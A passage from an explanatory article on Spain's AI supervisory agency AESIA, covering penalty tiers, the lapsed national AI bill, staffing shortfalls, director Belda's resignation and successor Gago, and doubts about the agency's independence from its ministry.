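| Failing to report a serious incident, or disobeying a supervisor's order | 7.5 to 15 million | 2% to 3% |
| Serious breaches, such as no human oversight of a biometric system that checks staff attendance, or an unlabelled deepfake | 500,000 to 7.5 million | 1% to 2% |

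It also showed that other bodies would enforce much of the Act. The data protection agency would handle prohibited biometric systems, the judiciary's governing council AI in the courts, the Bank of Spain credit scoring, and the insurance regulator insurance. Existing regulators would keep responsibility for products such as lifts and toys. AESIA would cover the remaining cases and chair a committee to coordinate the other authorities. In the 2026 version, AESIA could also temporarily take over from some product regulators that lacked the means to do the work.

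Belda could therefore promise that AESIA would be ready, but not that Spain as a whole would be. The ministry had assumed that the draft law would cost nothing, partly because other supervisors could sign agreements with AESIA for technical help. In its opinion on the draft, the data protection agency, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD, 2026), replied that this ignored the work of handling complaints, incident reports, product withdrawals and much else, and that an independent authority should not rely on another agency. It had already asked for about 3 million euros for an AI unit with 31 posts and seven support staff, and it now wanted another 450,000 for the tasks added in the newer draft. It argued that without the money it could not do the work, and Spain would breach the Act's requirement to give supervisors adequate resources. The AEPD has an interest in getting a bigger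 budget, but it is hard to see how a new supervisory job could cost nothing.

The government had promised to use an urgent procedure. The public hearing was quick. ESMARTCITY (2025) reported a deadline of 26 March, 15 days after the cabinet first approved the draft. But the cabinet did not give the next formal approval and send the bill to parliament until 26 May 2026, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). By then the penalties should have been available for almost ten months, and Belda had left more than four months earlier.

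The bill had also become a bill for an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress, the lower house. Congress sent it to the economy committee on 8 June and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments, but the bill never reached a final vote. On 5 October the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called an early election for 29 November. Caballero's *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (2026) listed the AI law among the measures that would lapse as a result. Only proposals from regional parliaments and citizens' initiatives survived the dissolution, according to Europa Press' *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (2026), published the day before the election.

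As of early December 2026, Spain has no AI law of its own and no bill before parliament. A new government would have to submit a bill again, and until one passes, AESIA's power to fine will have the same doubtful basis as it did under Belda.

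## Running the agency, and the departure of January 2026

AESIA was short of staff as well as legal powers. When Belda arrived in June 2024, the agency had no employees, and it did not get an office for another eight months.

### Hiring

Belda issued his first call for applicants on 2 July 2024, three weeks into the job. BOE's *Resolución de 13 de septiembre de 2024* (2024) lists three posts for heads of division. All three were open only to senior civil servants, so nobody from a private company could apply. Belda filled only the budgets post, with a civil engineer from the transport ministry. The posts in general affairs and human resources stayed vacant, although the agency still had to hire almost all its staff.

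More calls followed, including one in the *Resolución de 12 de marzo de 2025* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, BOE, 2025). On 8 May the Governing Council agreed to Belda's proposal for a new head of one of AESIA's two operating branches, according to the BOE.

The government had expected AESIA to grow much faster. In the parliamentary answer that La Voz de Ibiza reported, it forecast 80 employees by 2025, but the agency had about 30 that August. In December the agency expected to have 55 in the next quarter, but at the end of April 2026 Gago told Congress that it had hired almost 40 people and was recruiting 19 more. Filling all those posts would have brought the total to 59.

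The government made the forecast of 80 staff, and Belda did not control the money, since the ministry was paying for the agency until it got its own budget. But hiring was his first task, and when he left, AESIA had at most about half the expected staff.

AESIA's staffing mattered to other supervisors because the ministry planned for it to help them with technical work. The plan assumed that AESIA already had the staff, according to the cost estimate quoted by the data protection agency (AEPD). The AI unit that the AEPD wanted for itself would have been nearly as large as the whole of AESIA in April 2026.

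### A borrowed floor in A Coruña

According to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2024), the city of A Coruña agreed on 18 June 2024 to lend the agency La Terraza, a building in gardens in the city centre, free for four years. The building needed a complete renovation, so the first employees worked from home.

In February 2025 they moved into part of the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría, which the city also lent. The Governing Council held its first in-person meeting in A Coruña there on 14 February (AESIA, 2025), and the minister, Óscar López, visited the same day. The AI Act's bans had taken effect 12 days earlier. AESIA also had a new website.

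The staff were still in temporary quarters in August. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) gives La Terraza as the agency's seat in September 2026, but La Terraza had been the official seat all along, so this does not prove that the staff had moved in. If the free loan runs from the day of signing, it ends in June 2028, and AESIA spent at least its first year elsewhere.

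### What the agency counted

AESIA reviewed its first year on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's penalties were due to start. It published some newer figures in December, when it announced Belda's successor, and Gago gave Congress another set in April 2026:

| Date | Events | Public enquiries | EU working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Over 100 since the agency began work | No figure | About 20 |
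| December 2025 | No figure | Over 500 | About 20 |
| April 2026 | Over 200 | Over 700 in the past year | Over 20 |

A hundred events in a year is about two a week, a lot for 30 people. In the August review, AESIA (2025) also claimed more than 12,000 "impacts" without defining the word. That is about 120 per event, so "impacts" may mean people in the audience. Explaining the law was a sensible use of the agency's time while its power to fine was in doubt.

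The enquiries are better evidence of demand, because people had to seek the agency out. There were seven hundred a year, or about 14 a week. Gago said they ranged from basic questions about AI to questions about how to apply the Act. AESIA did not say how many came from companies or how long it took to answer them.

None of these figures is about supervision. The August review mentions that AESIA was monitoring the market for prohibited systems, but it does not give the number of systems examined, complaints investigated or products withdrawn. An agency without the power to fine can still count its checks and publish the totals while keeping individual cases confidential. The most likely reason for leaving the totals out is that they were small.

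The working groups belong to the European Commission's AI Office, and Gago told Congress that they dealt with matters such as technical standards, sandboxes and the criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk. These decisions matter to companies, and Spain sent as many people as the EU allowed. But other countries attend too, and Spain's attendance does not show how much it influenced the outcomes. Twenty groups must also have taken up a lot of a small staff's time.

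One group worked on applying the Act in health care. AESIA did not say whom it sent or what part Belda played, though he would have been an obvious delegate given his years in drug design and medical devices.

Belda spoke about the groups during a tour of Spanish technology institutions in late 2025. On 10 November he visited CITIC, a research centre at the University of A Coruña, where researchers presented their work on responsible AI and its use in education. *UDC's ICT Research Center welcomes AESIA Director, Ignasi Belda* (CITIC, 2025) quotes him as saying that A Coruña was helping to shape the governance of AI in Europe. He also described a training plan, and the centre's director suggested working on it together because CITIC had experience with young people, older adults and small firms. They discussed future collaboration but announced no agreement.

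### The resignation

On 18 December 2025, just over five weeks after that visit, the Governing Council members present voted unanimously to end Belda's term at his own request, effective 6 January 2026. The one-sentence decision, in BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), also thanks Belda for his services. It calls the departure a *cese*, a word Spanish officials use for both resignations and dismissals, but adds "a petición propia" ("at his own request").

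Neither the gazette nor AESIA's announcement of the succession gives a reason, and Belda does not seem to have explained the decision publicly. His next job does not seem to have been announced either.

Belda served for just under 19 months, about five months short of the two years the 2024 call had asked candidates to plan for.

### A successor from the ministry

The council appointed Alberto Gago at the same meeting, and Gago started on 7 January, according to a separate resolution in the BOE. The ministry must therefore have known of Belda's decision early enough to choose a replacement.

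It is unclear how it did so. In 2024 the ministry held an open call, which drew applicants from business and universities (esmartcity.es, 2024), and asked outside experts for advice. AESIA's statement on Gago's appointment (2025) mentions no call, other candidates or panel.

The two directors had very different careers. Belda came from science and business, outside the ministry. Gago's background is in translation, European law, data protection and international relations. He spent eight years at the European Commission, working on health policy and then helping to draft EU data-sharing laws. He then advised Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI for four years, taking part in negotiating the AI Act, designing the sandbox and setting up AESIA. Immediately before joining AESIA, he ran the office that handled the same department's digital strategy and international work.

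Belda knew more about building AI, but Gago was probably better suited to the agency's immediate work. Much of that work was dealing with Brussels, coordinating other Spanish authorities and interpreting a European law that Gago had helped to negotiate.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública said in its announcement that the appointment was meant to promote "a new stage of the agency" and to give citizens security and confidence in using AI. Belda had talked more about competitiveness and the burden on companies, so this was a change of emphasis. Governments often greet a new appointment with phrases like "a new stage", so it need not imply criticism of Belda, and AESIA credited him in its statement with launching the agency, helping with the sandbox and opening the enquiry channel.

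### Gago before Congress

Gago appeared before Congress's economy committee on 30 April 2026, less than four months into the job, so much of the work he described had begun under Belda. The session was formally about a bill on digital services and the media, which gave AESIA no powers. The conservative People's Party had requested his appearance, and its spokesman, Pedreño, said the party had been asking to hear AESIA's director since June 2024. This suggests that Belda never appeared before the committee.

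According to the transcript published by Congreso de los Diputados (2026), Gago said that AESIA had not detected any prohibited practices in Spain. A deputy from the left-wing Sumar group asked how it could be so sure. Gago replied that AESIA's technical teams followed up on questions from the public, news reports and systems that organisations had announced, and did their own research.

He also said the result meant that Spain was complying with the law. That does not follow, because AESIA had fewer than 40 staff, some of them busy with events and working groups, and could easily have missed hidden or rare uses.

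The most concrete supervision he described was of Grok, the family of AI models on the social network X. AESIA was running technical tests on the models and planned to send the results to the European Commission for its own investigations. This was a good use of a small agency, because the Commission had powers over X that AESIA did not. AESIA was also working with Spain's Women's Institute on how the network treats women and girls.

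Pedreño welcomed Gago and called the agency essential, but he questioned its claim to be a model for Europe. He said that it had 59 employees instead of the planned 80, and that its website had contained almost nothing three months earlier. The complaint about the website seems exaggerated, since AESIA had published its 16 guides in December, but the one about staffing was fair. Gago had said several times that the agency was working at full capacity, and he did not return to the staff numbers in his closing remarks.

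Foreign governments were more interested in AESIA's advice. Gago listed Armenia, Turkey, Ukraine and Moldova among the countries AESIA was helping under an EU programme. By the end of September, officials from Poland and Lithuania had also visited A Coruña to learn how Spain applied the Act, as part of a project that Código Cero says the Commission chose from more than 300 proposals. Spain's bill on penalties was still in Congress at the time.

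### How independent is AESIA?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". AESIA's director depends on the Secretary of State for the job, and the Secretary of State's ministry can outvote the rest of the Governing Council. In December 2025 the Secretary of State, María González Veracruz, chose Gago, who came from her own department. AESIA's statement gives his close knowledge of the department as the main reason he was right for the post.

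This probably does not breach Article 70, which governs how an authority uses its powers, not how its head is appointed. AESIA's director, not the Secretary of State, decides penalty cases. The Act also builds on EU product-safety law, and ministries in many countries supervise product safety themselves.

European data protection law requires a term of at least four years for the heads of supervisory authorities, allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or when they no longer meet the conditions for the job, and forbids them to take instructions. AESIA's director has none of these protections.

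Jove Villares, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Oviedo, makes a related criticism of the EU in *La gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* (2025). He points out that the AI Office is part of the Commission and has no duty of independence like the one in Article 70, although its investigations can lead to fines. He calls this a bad precedent because the EU demands more of its member states than of itself. Spain formally accepted the duty, but AESIA's place under a ministry looks a lot like the AI Office's place in the Commission.

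Under the draft Spanish AI law, a directorate of the same department would also approve and oversee the notified bodies that assess high-risk systems, with power to penalise them. The AEPD, which would act as a notified body in some cases, objected that such oversight would conflict with its own independence.

The ministry's influence matters most when AESIA has to judge the government's own AI. Pedreño asked Gago how the agency made sure that the government's ALIA models did not use copyrighted works without permission. Gago did not answer, even when Pedreño repeated the question. Gago could reasonably have replied that the Commission supervises general-purpose models, but silence looked bad coming from the head of an agency under the ministry.

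Gago instead used his closing remarks to ask every party to support a government proposal to make the competition authority Spain's coordinator for digital services, which he admitted was not directly AESIA's business. He sounded more like a member of the government than an independent regulator. Independent regulators do sometimes argue for new laws, but usually in their own field.

There is no public evidence that the ministry interfered in a case while Belda was director, but there were also no known penalty cases during that time. Giving the director a fixed term and limiting the grounds for dismissal would remove much of the doubt about interference. The government could probably do both by amending AESIA's statute, without waiting for a new AI law.
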